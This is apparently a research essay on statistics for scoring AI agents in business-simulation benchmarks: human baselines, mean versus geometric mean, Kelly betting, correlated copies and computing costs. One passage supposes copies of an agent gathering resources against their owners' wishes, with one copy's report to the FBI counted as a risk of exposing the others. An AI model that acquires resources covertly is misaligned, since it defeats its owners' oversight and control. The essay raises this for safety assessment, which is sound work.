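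If a person stops on simulated day 67, their results should be compared with the models' results on day 67. *DISCOVERYWORLD* (2024), a simulation of scientific research, shows how to keep conditions the same across people. It gave 11 scientists the same version of each task and an hour to complete it, and excluded retries from the results.

**Repeated attempts by the same person** are the requirement that the business benchmarks most often miss. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines a consistent agent as one that produces similar results under identical conditions. Researchers test this by running the same model again, so the human equivalent is having the same person play again.

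Suppose one person earns $1,900 and $2,100 in two runs, and another earns $900 and $1,100. The standard deviation of all four results is about $590, but each person's results have a standard deviation of only about $140. If each person had done only one run, researchers would see a large gap between the two and might conclude that humans are unreliable, even though each person is quite steady.

*StoreBench* collected repeated results, but one participant supplied ten and four supplied only one each. The researchers also gave more of the later work to people who had performed well. This could have inflated the baseline, although weighting each person equally raises the average score slightly, from 0.708 to 0.724. Four more people worked at least one shift but contributed none of the reported results. If they left because they were doing badly, the baseline would omit some of the failures that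 matter most for reliability.

People also learn between attempts, while a model normally starts each run with no memory of the last. Researchers could reduce this advantage by changing the products, suppliers and demand each time, and could report first attempts separately. Some learning would remain, because a person who was once surprised by a late delivery will probably check the storeroom next time.

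A reasonable human baseline could cost about $9,000, roughly the price of 11 runs of GPT-6 Astra. Twelve people, paid $50 an hour, could each play three sessions of 67 simulated days, which would take about 180 hours in total at the first participant's pace. If none of the 36 sessions collapsed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 8%, or somewhat higher because sessions by the same person are not fully independent.

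## Average, typical and worst outcomes as measures of resource accumulation

More runs make an average more precise, but they don't settle whether the average is the right measure. Suppose an agent runs a vending machine five times, starting each run with $500, and finishes with $4,000, $4,000, $2,500, $476 and $476. A second operator finishes each run with $844, the net worth reached by the one human participant in the first Vending-Bench. Researchers could reasonably call either of them better at accumulating money, depending on how they summarize the five results.

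### Seven measures of the same runs

| Measure | How to calculate it | Uneven agent | Steady operator | Uneven agent if its bad runs end at $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the results and divide by five | $2,290 | $844 | $2,100 |
| Median | Take the middle result | $2,500 | $844 | $2,500 |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the results and take the fifth root | $1,554 | $844 | $132 |
| Minimum | Take the worst result | $476 | $844 | $1 |
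| Average of the worst share | Average the worst two of five | $476 | $844 | $1 |
| Probability of ruin | Count the share of runs in which the money runs out | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Best run | Take the highest result | $4,000 | $844 | $4,000 |

The uneven agent does better on the mean, the median, the geometric mean and the best run. The steady operator does better only on the minimum and the average of the worst two runs. These two measures are equal for the uneven agent because both its bad runs ended at $476. An agent that gave up after twelve days in the first Vending-Bench still had $476, so it lost little money by collapsing. If both bad runs had instead ended at $1, too little to pay the next day's $2 fee, the uneven agent's mean would fall by only 8% and its median would not change. Its geometric mean would fall by more than 90%, to far below the steady operator's $844.

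The median describes a typical run but does not reflect how bad the bad runs are. It can also change sharply because of a single run. If a third run of the uneven agent had collapsed, the median would have dropped from $2,500 to $476.

The minimum tends to fall as researchers add runs. The average of the worst tenth of runs is steadier because it uses a fixed share of the results, such as ten out of 100 or 100 out of 1,000. With five runs, though, the worst tenth is less than one run, and few published results include enough runs for this measure.

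Halving any one of five results lowers their geometric mean by 13%, whether that result is $4,000 or $4. The drop in the arithmetic mean depends on the result's dollar value, so halving one of the agent's $4,000 results lowers it by $400, while halving one of the $476 results lowers it by only $48.

### The geometric mean on the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard

Visitors to the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard can switch the ranking by Andon Labs from the arithmetic to the geometric mean. For the leading models this should make little difference, because none of their runs came close to zero. When results don't differ too widely, the geometric mean is roughly

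mean × (1 − variance ÷ (2 × mean²))

where the variance is the average squared distance of the runs from their mean. The leaderboard's undefined ± figure matters again here. If it is a standard deviation, Claude Opus 5's geometric mean is about $11,000 and Claude Opus 4.7's about $10,900, so they stay in second and third place. If it is a standard error from five runs, the figures are about $10,400 and $10,700, and the two models swap places. GPT-5.6 Terra, the steadiest model in the top ten, would also overtake GPT-5.5.

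The switch should matter more further down the table. An agent that stops working in Vending-Bench 2 can't pay a year's fees out of its opening $500, so a run that collapses ends close to zero. The geometric mean then depends heavily on the exact final balances of the collapsed runs. In the invented example, it is $331 if the two bad runs end at $10, $132 if they end at $1 and $21 if they end at one cent. The difference between $10 and one cent would matter little to a business owner, but it changes the score by a factor of 16. A single result of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other results, and a negative result can leave it undefined.

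For this reason, the measure would not distinguish between models in EnterpriseArena, the lending company simulation, where Han and colleagues give every bankrupt run a score of zero. All 11 models went bankrupt at least once, so they would all tie at zero, including Qwen3.5-9B, which survived 80% of its runs, and GPT-5.4, which survived none. The mean score and the survival rate do distinguish between the models, but they rank some of them differently. For example, GLM-5 has a slightly higher mean than Gemini 3.1 Pro but survived less often.

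A high geometric mean doesn't guarantee a low risk of failure, so failures should be counted directly. Suppose a business has to close if its balance falls below $300. One agent ends half its runs at $250 and half at $4,000, which gives a geometric mean of $1,000. Another always ends at $900. The first has the higher geometric mean but fails in half its runs. *Geometric-Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long-Term Survival Probability* makes a similar argument about populations of animals and plants.

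### What happens when an agent reinvests everything

The geometric mean is sensitive to bad runs, but a better reason to use it is that it describes growth. For example, an agent might put all its money into a business every year, with a 90% chance of growing it by 50% and a 10% chance of losing everything. The average value of a dollar is then $1.35 after one year (0.9 × $1.50) and about $20 after ten. But only 35% of agents survive all ten years (0.9¹⁰). Those agents have almost 58 times their stake and the rest have nothing, so no agent ends up with the average.

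Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out what to do about this. He imagined a gambler who gets tips over an unreliable wire before the results of games become public. Each tip is right with probability *q* and wrong with probability *p*, and the bets pay even money. A gambler who stakes everything on every tip has the highest expected wealth, but is certain to go broke sooner or later. Kelly had the gambler stake only a fraction ℓ of the money each time, so that in the long run it grows at the rate

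G = *q* log(1 + ℓ) + *p* log(1 − ℓ)

This is highest when ℓ = *q* − *p*. If the tips are right 90% of the time, the gambler should stake 80% of their money.

The same method works for the invented business. If the agent invests a fraction *f* of its money and keeps the rest in cash, its growth rate is 0.9 × ln(1 + 0.5*f*) + 0.1 × ln(1 − *f*), which is highest at *f* = 0.7. At that fraction, the agent's money grows by 35% in a good year and falls by 70% in a bad one.

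| After ten years | Invests everything | Keeps 30% in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, as a multiple of the stake | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Median | 0 | 4.5 |
| Best case (no bad years) | 57.7 | 20.1 |
| Chance of losing everything | 65% | 0% |
| Chance of ending below the stake | 65% | 26% |

Keeping a cash reserve cuts the mean outcome by more than half but raises the median from zero to 4.5 times the stake. A benchmark that ranks agents by mean outcome would rank the agent that invests everything above the one that keeps a reserve.

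Kelly wrote that this reasoning requires a gambler who can reinvest profits and vary how much to bet. If the gambler can bet only one dollar a week and can't reinvest the winnings, the best plan is to maximize the expected gain on each bet. If the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune. An agent in Vending-Bench 2 is judged only on its bank balance after one year, so it has no reason to protect its ability to trade in the following year.

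### Peters and his critics

Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, used this point to criticize economic theory. In his example, a player tosses a coin and gains 50% of their wealth on heads or loses 40% on tails. The average gain is 5% a toss. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a toss. If many players each start with $100 and toss 100 times, their average wealth will be about $13,150 and the median player will have 52 cents. Peters calls a process ergodic when the average over many players equals what one player gets over a long time, which is not true of wealth in this game.

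Peters argues that an average over possible outcomes describes an individual only if that individual can share money with "an ensemble of copies of myself that cannot be accessed". In the earlier paper *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) distinguish two kinds of repetition. If each round adds or subtracts an amount that doesn't depend on current wealth, the expected change in dollars also describes long-run growth. If each round multiplies wealth by some factor, the expected change in the logarithm of wealth describes long-run growth, which amounts to using the geometric mean of the factors.

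Economists have attacked this work on several grounds. Paul Samuelson had already raised one objection against Kelly's followers. *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (Samuelson, 2011), a reprint of a 1971 paper, rejects the idea that a long enough series of investments makes the geometric mean the right goal for everybody. It is the right goal for people whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their wealth. Someone who fears losses more should take less risk, however long the series.

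Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, derives both rules for an investor choosing between stocks and a safe asset. If stocks return 8% on average with a volatility of 20% and the safe asset returns 3%, an investor maximizes growth by borrowing to put 125% of their wealth into stocks. An investor three times as averse to risk would put in about 42%. Toda considers Samuelson's objection valid only for people who accept standard utility theory. He instead criticizes growth maximization for making few testable predictions, and doubts that it can determine how much a person should spend and save at each stage of life. An agent that had to pay for its own computing would face a version of that problem, since it couldn't reinvest everything.

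Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility needs no parallel copies, because it can describe a one-time choice. They also give an example that is a problem for ranking by growth rate. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that each last three rounds. The first divides their wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves them with a fraction of a cent. The second multiplies it by ten every round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of reducing it to practically nothing. More than 99.9% of people who chose the second would end up with $10 million. But the rare outcome is so close to zero that the first process has the higher average growth rate. The example is deliberately extreme, but the result has the same cause as the drop from $132 to $21 in the vending example.

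Even a sensible growth strategy can do badly over a long time. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) describes a simulation of 1,000 investors who each started with 1,000 and made 700 bets with an average profit of 14% on the amount staked.

| | Kelly's stakes | Half of Kelly's stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean final wealth | 48,135 | 13,069 |
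| Median | 17,269 | 8,043 |
| Best | 483,883 | 111,770 |
| Worst | 18 | 145 |
| Investors who finished with a gain | 87.0% | 95.4% |

The larger stakes do better on the mean, the median and the best result, and worse on the other two measures. Ziemba grants that Samuelson's points are correct in theory but still defends the method in practice, often with smaller stakes. The worst result, 18, would be easy to miss with fewer investors. If only one of the 1,000 investors fell that low, a random sample of five would have a 0.5% chance of including that investor.

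*On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* adds that the growth strategy can take a very long time to win when investments are risky, and gives business ventures as a typical case. One simulated year may therefore be too short to show which agent would end up richer.

The dispute is about what people want, or ought to want, from their money, and it does not change the arithmetic of the business that fails one year in ten. For measuring an agent's capacity to accumulate resources, that arithmetic is enough to show that the mean and the typical result can differ enormously when an agent keeps reinvesting, and that the gap widens with time. After 50 years, the mean would be more than three million times the stake, and about one agent in 200 would still be in business.

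### Many copies with shared money

Peters objects to averages because people can't share money with copies of themselves. But a company that runs AI agents can start 100 copies of the same model, collect what they earn and write off the ones that fail.

If 100 copies of the uneven vending agent followed the pattern above, they would finish with $229,040 in total, compared with $84,400 for 100 steady operators. The 40 failed copies would have lost $24 each, and even if they had lost everything, the total would be $210,000. For this owner the mean is the right measure, and the worst run hardly matters because a failed copy can't lose more than the $500 the owner put into it.

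An owner who watches the agents and replaces failed copies can do better than the mean. In the first Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run failed within about 18 simulated days. If 40% of new copies failed, the owner would see an average of two failures for every three successes. At $24 per failure, that costs $16 per successful copy. Successful copies average $3,500, so, ignoring lost time, the owner would earn much more than the mean of $2,290 suggests. But someone has to notice the failures, so this result is a weaker measure of what the agents could do on their own.

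Pooling also makes the business that fails one year in ten much safer, as long as the copies fail independently. With 100 copies, about ten would fail each year, the other 90 would share their money with the replacements, and the group would grow by roughly 35% a year. If the copies always failed together, the group would be no safer than one agent, with a 65% chance of losing everything within ten years.

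Copies of one model have the same weights, and often the same instructions, so they may well make the same mistake. A modest correlation is enough to remove most of the benefit of having many of them. The standard deviation of the average of *n* copies is

standard deviation of one copy × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *n*)

where ρ is the correlation between any two copies. Single runs of the uneven agent have a standard deviation of about $1,766. With 100 independent copies, the standard deviation of the average is $177. With a correlation of 0.3 it is $978, about the same as for three independent copies, and no number of extra copies could bring it below $967.

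Rare shared failures matter most for survival. Suppose each copy still fails one year in ten, but a single error also ruins all of them once every 100 years on average. The group then has a 90% chance of surviving ten years, compared with 35% for one agent, and a 61% chance of surviving 50 years. Adding copies would not improve either of the group's figures.

The simulations give some reason to expect shared failures. Several models made the delivery error that Backlund and Petersson described, and two GPT-5.5 runs in E-Commerce Bench, the online store simulation, went bankrupt on the same day. But a shared weakness doesn't make every copy fail at once. The other three GPT-5.5 runs faced the same market and survived, and AutoVend's runs differed widely within a single simulated world.

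These runs can't show how strongly the results of real copies would be correlated, because each run had its own simulation. Real copies would buy from the same suppliers, depend on the same computing provider and perhaps compete for the same customers. A test could put 20 copies of one model in one market, introduce a late delivery or a fraudulent supplier, and count how many failed together.

In biology, *Short-term insurance versus long-term bet-hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* explains that a lineage's long-term success depends on the geometric mean of its reproductive success in each generation, because growth multiplies across generations. Individuals with the same genes can all suffer in the same bad year, and some organisms reduce this risk by producing varied offspring. An owner of AI agents could similarly use several different models, although the delivery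 error suggests that different models can share a weakness.

Copies could also endanger one another by attracting attention. The Sonnet agent that tried to report its daily fees to the FBI lost very little money, but if an agent were gathering resources against its owners' wishes, a message like that from one copy could expose all the others. If each of 100 copies had a 1% chance of doing something similar, the chance that at least one would is 63%. The probability of a bad run would therefore matter even if the copies shared their money and the bad run itself lost almost none.

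### Whether these businesses compound

The argument for the geometric mean depends on an agent being able to reinvest what it earns. In Vending-Bench it mostly can't, because once its only machine is full of good products, more money in the bank doesn't bring in more customers. A full machine that earns $41 a day, GPT-6 Astra's average, earns that much whether the agent has $2,000 or $12,000 in the bank.

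The invented results show how much this matters. If the uneven agent could put its whole balance into each new run and earn in proportion, its five runs in a row would turn $500 into about $145,000:

$500 × 8 × 8 × 5 × 0.952 × 0.952 ≈ $145,000

But a single machine doesn't earn eight times as much when its owner is eight times as rich. If each run instead added the same number of dollars as before, the agent would have $9,452 after all five, which is the opening $500 plus five times the mean gain. The arithmetic mean therefore describes this business better.

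AutoVend gives the agent 20 machines that each hold at most 200 units. The starting 40,000 yuan would fill all of them even if the goods cost 10 yuan each. Shi and colleagues compared an early month, days 16 to 45, with a late one, days 136 to 165. Every model's assets grew more slowly on average in the late month, and growth slowed in 13 of the 15 individual runs. If the agents had been compounding their money, growth in yuan should have sped up. Shi and colleagues caution that seasonal changes in demand may explain some of the slowdown, but a fixed number of machines would be expected to stop compounding early.

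In MerchantBench, where the store can have at most 50 listings, early profits can pay for more orders, and the three people moved to more expensive products as they grew richer. Profits therefore compound, at least until the listing limit or the number of customers limits growth. The startup in CEO-Bench has more room to grow, but the best run still ended with less than 13 times its starting money.

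In most of these simulations, cash is scarce at the start and plentiful later. An agent is most likely to go bankrupt in the first weeks, and a bad order that would bankrupt it early on is only a small loss once it has $10,000. A real agent that kept spending its profits on new machines would stay at risk for much longer, so the best models' low bankruptcy rates over one simulated year are weak evidence of how they would handle continuous expansion.

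The leaderboard's geometric mean is a reasonable way to penalize bad runs, but it doesn't measure how fast an agent could multiply its money. Andon Labs could measure that by letting agents in Vending-Bench rent more machines at $2 a day each. An agent would then have to decide how much money to spend on expansion and how much to keep in reserve, which is the same choice Kelly's gambler faces.

### The best run as a warning

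A single very good run matters most when researchers use Vending-Bench as a warning that models can acquire capital. Such a run shows that the model has the necessary skills, even if it doesn't use them every time. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, beat the human baseline in the only one of its five runs that didn't fail early.

Someone who can run a model repeatedly may need only one success. If one run in five succeeds on average, ten independent runs have an 89% chance of at least one success. A developer who looked only at the average or worst run would underestimate what a persistent user could achieve with such a model.

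The best result tends to rise as researchers add runs, just as the minimum tends to fall, so comparing best results is fair only between models with the same number of runs. A single excellent result may also be due largely to luck, so it makes sense to repeat the run in the same simulated world before treating the result as evidence of a stable ability.

Andon Labs fits a trend line through the leading models' scores and finds that they have risen by $822 a month. The leaderboard's scores are averages, which are useful to a company deciding whether to use an agent. A second trend line through the best runs would be more useful for a safety assessment, because a dangerous ability could appear in occasional runs well before it raised the average.

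### Subtracting the cost of the model

An agent that costs more to run than it earns hasn't accumulated anything. Shi and colleagues divide each AutoVend run's growth in net assets by the estimated cost of the computing it used. The table also includes the approximate cost per run, calculated from their figures.

| | Mean growth in net assets (yuan) | Growth per dollar of computing (yuan) | Approximate computing cost per run |
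|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 269,350 | 1,117 | $241 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 108,430 | 7,023 | $15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93,920 | 31,010 | $3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 63,040 | 3,235 | $19 |
| Kimi K3 | 51,520 | 1,920 | $27 |

GPT-6.1 Sol earned the most but had the lowest growth per dollar spent on computing. It earned about 2.9 times as much as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and cost about 80 times as much to run. An owner with one network of machines should still choose Sol, because its gain is larger even after computing costs. At about 7 yuan to the dollar, computing cost about 1,700 yuan for Sol and about 20 yuan for DeepSeek. After subtracting these costs, Sol gained more than 267,000 yuan and DeepSeek just under 94,000.

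The ratio would matter more to an owner who was short of computing but had plenty of everything else. In this simulation, money and machines run short long before computing does. For the price of one Sol run, an owner could run DeepSeek 80 times and earn about 7.5 million yuan, but those runs would need 1,600 vending machines and 3.2 million yuan of opening cash.

On Vending-Bench 2, subtracting model fees reduces GPT-6 Astra's average lead over GPT-6 Sol from $1,087 a run to $381. The true difference is uncertain. Andon Labs calculates fees without the discount that providers give for cached text, which a model has already processed, so a real owner might pay less. The simulation also charges agents for the text they write, so subtracting the real fees partly counts the same cost twice.

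EnterpriseArena's charge for tool calls is too small to affect the ranking much. An agent that used every permitted call would lose $13.2 million, less than a tenth of the two finance professionals' average score.

Wages would also reduce a human participant's gain. The participant in the first Vending-Bench gained $344 in five hours. At $50 an hour, wages would have been $250, leaving $94, or less than $19 per hour worked.

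Failed runs also use computing, which is another reason to report costs run by run. If each run of the uneven agent cost $500, its mean would drop from $2,290 to $1,790, but the two bad runs would end at −$24 and its geometric mean would no longer be meaningful.

### Which measure answers which question

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked third and fourth by mean assets in E-Commerce Bench, where each business starts with 100,000 yuan. If GPT-5.5's two bankrupt runs ended with almost nothing, the published means and standard deviations limit what the typical and worst outcomes could have been.

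| What somebody wants to know | Measure | GPT-5.5 (thousand yuan) | Claude Opus 4.8 (thousand yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much would many independent copies earn for one owner? | Arithmetic mean | 702 | 498 |
| How does a typical run end? | Median | 757 to 963 | 291 to 705 |
| Would one agent's money grow if it staked everything again and again? | Geometric mean | Under 70 | 406 to 467 |
| How bad are the bad runs? | Average of the worst two | About 0 | At least 245 |
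| How often does the business fail? | Share of bankrupt runs | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| What is the model capable of? | Best run | 1,377 to 1,583 | At most 911 |

The geometric mean for GPT-5.5 assumes that each bankrupt run left 1,000 yuan, and would be lower if those runs left less. It also assumes that a business can grow in proportion to the money put into it, which four online stores probably couldn't do for long.

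GPT-5.5 is the better choice for an owner with many stores in separate markets, and the more worrying model for someone who wants to know how much money an AI agent could make. Opus 4.8 looks like the better choice for someone with one store and no savings to start another. That person has the most reason to ask for more runs, because five per model are too few to be sure that Opus 4.8 goes bankrupt less often.
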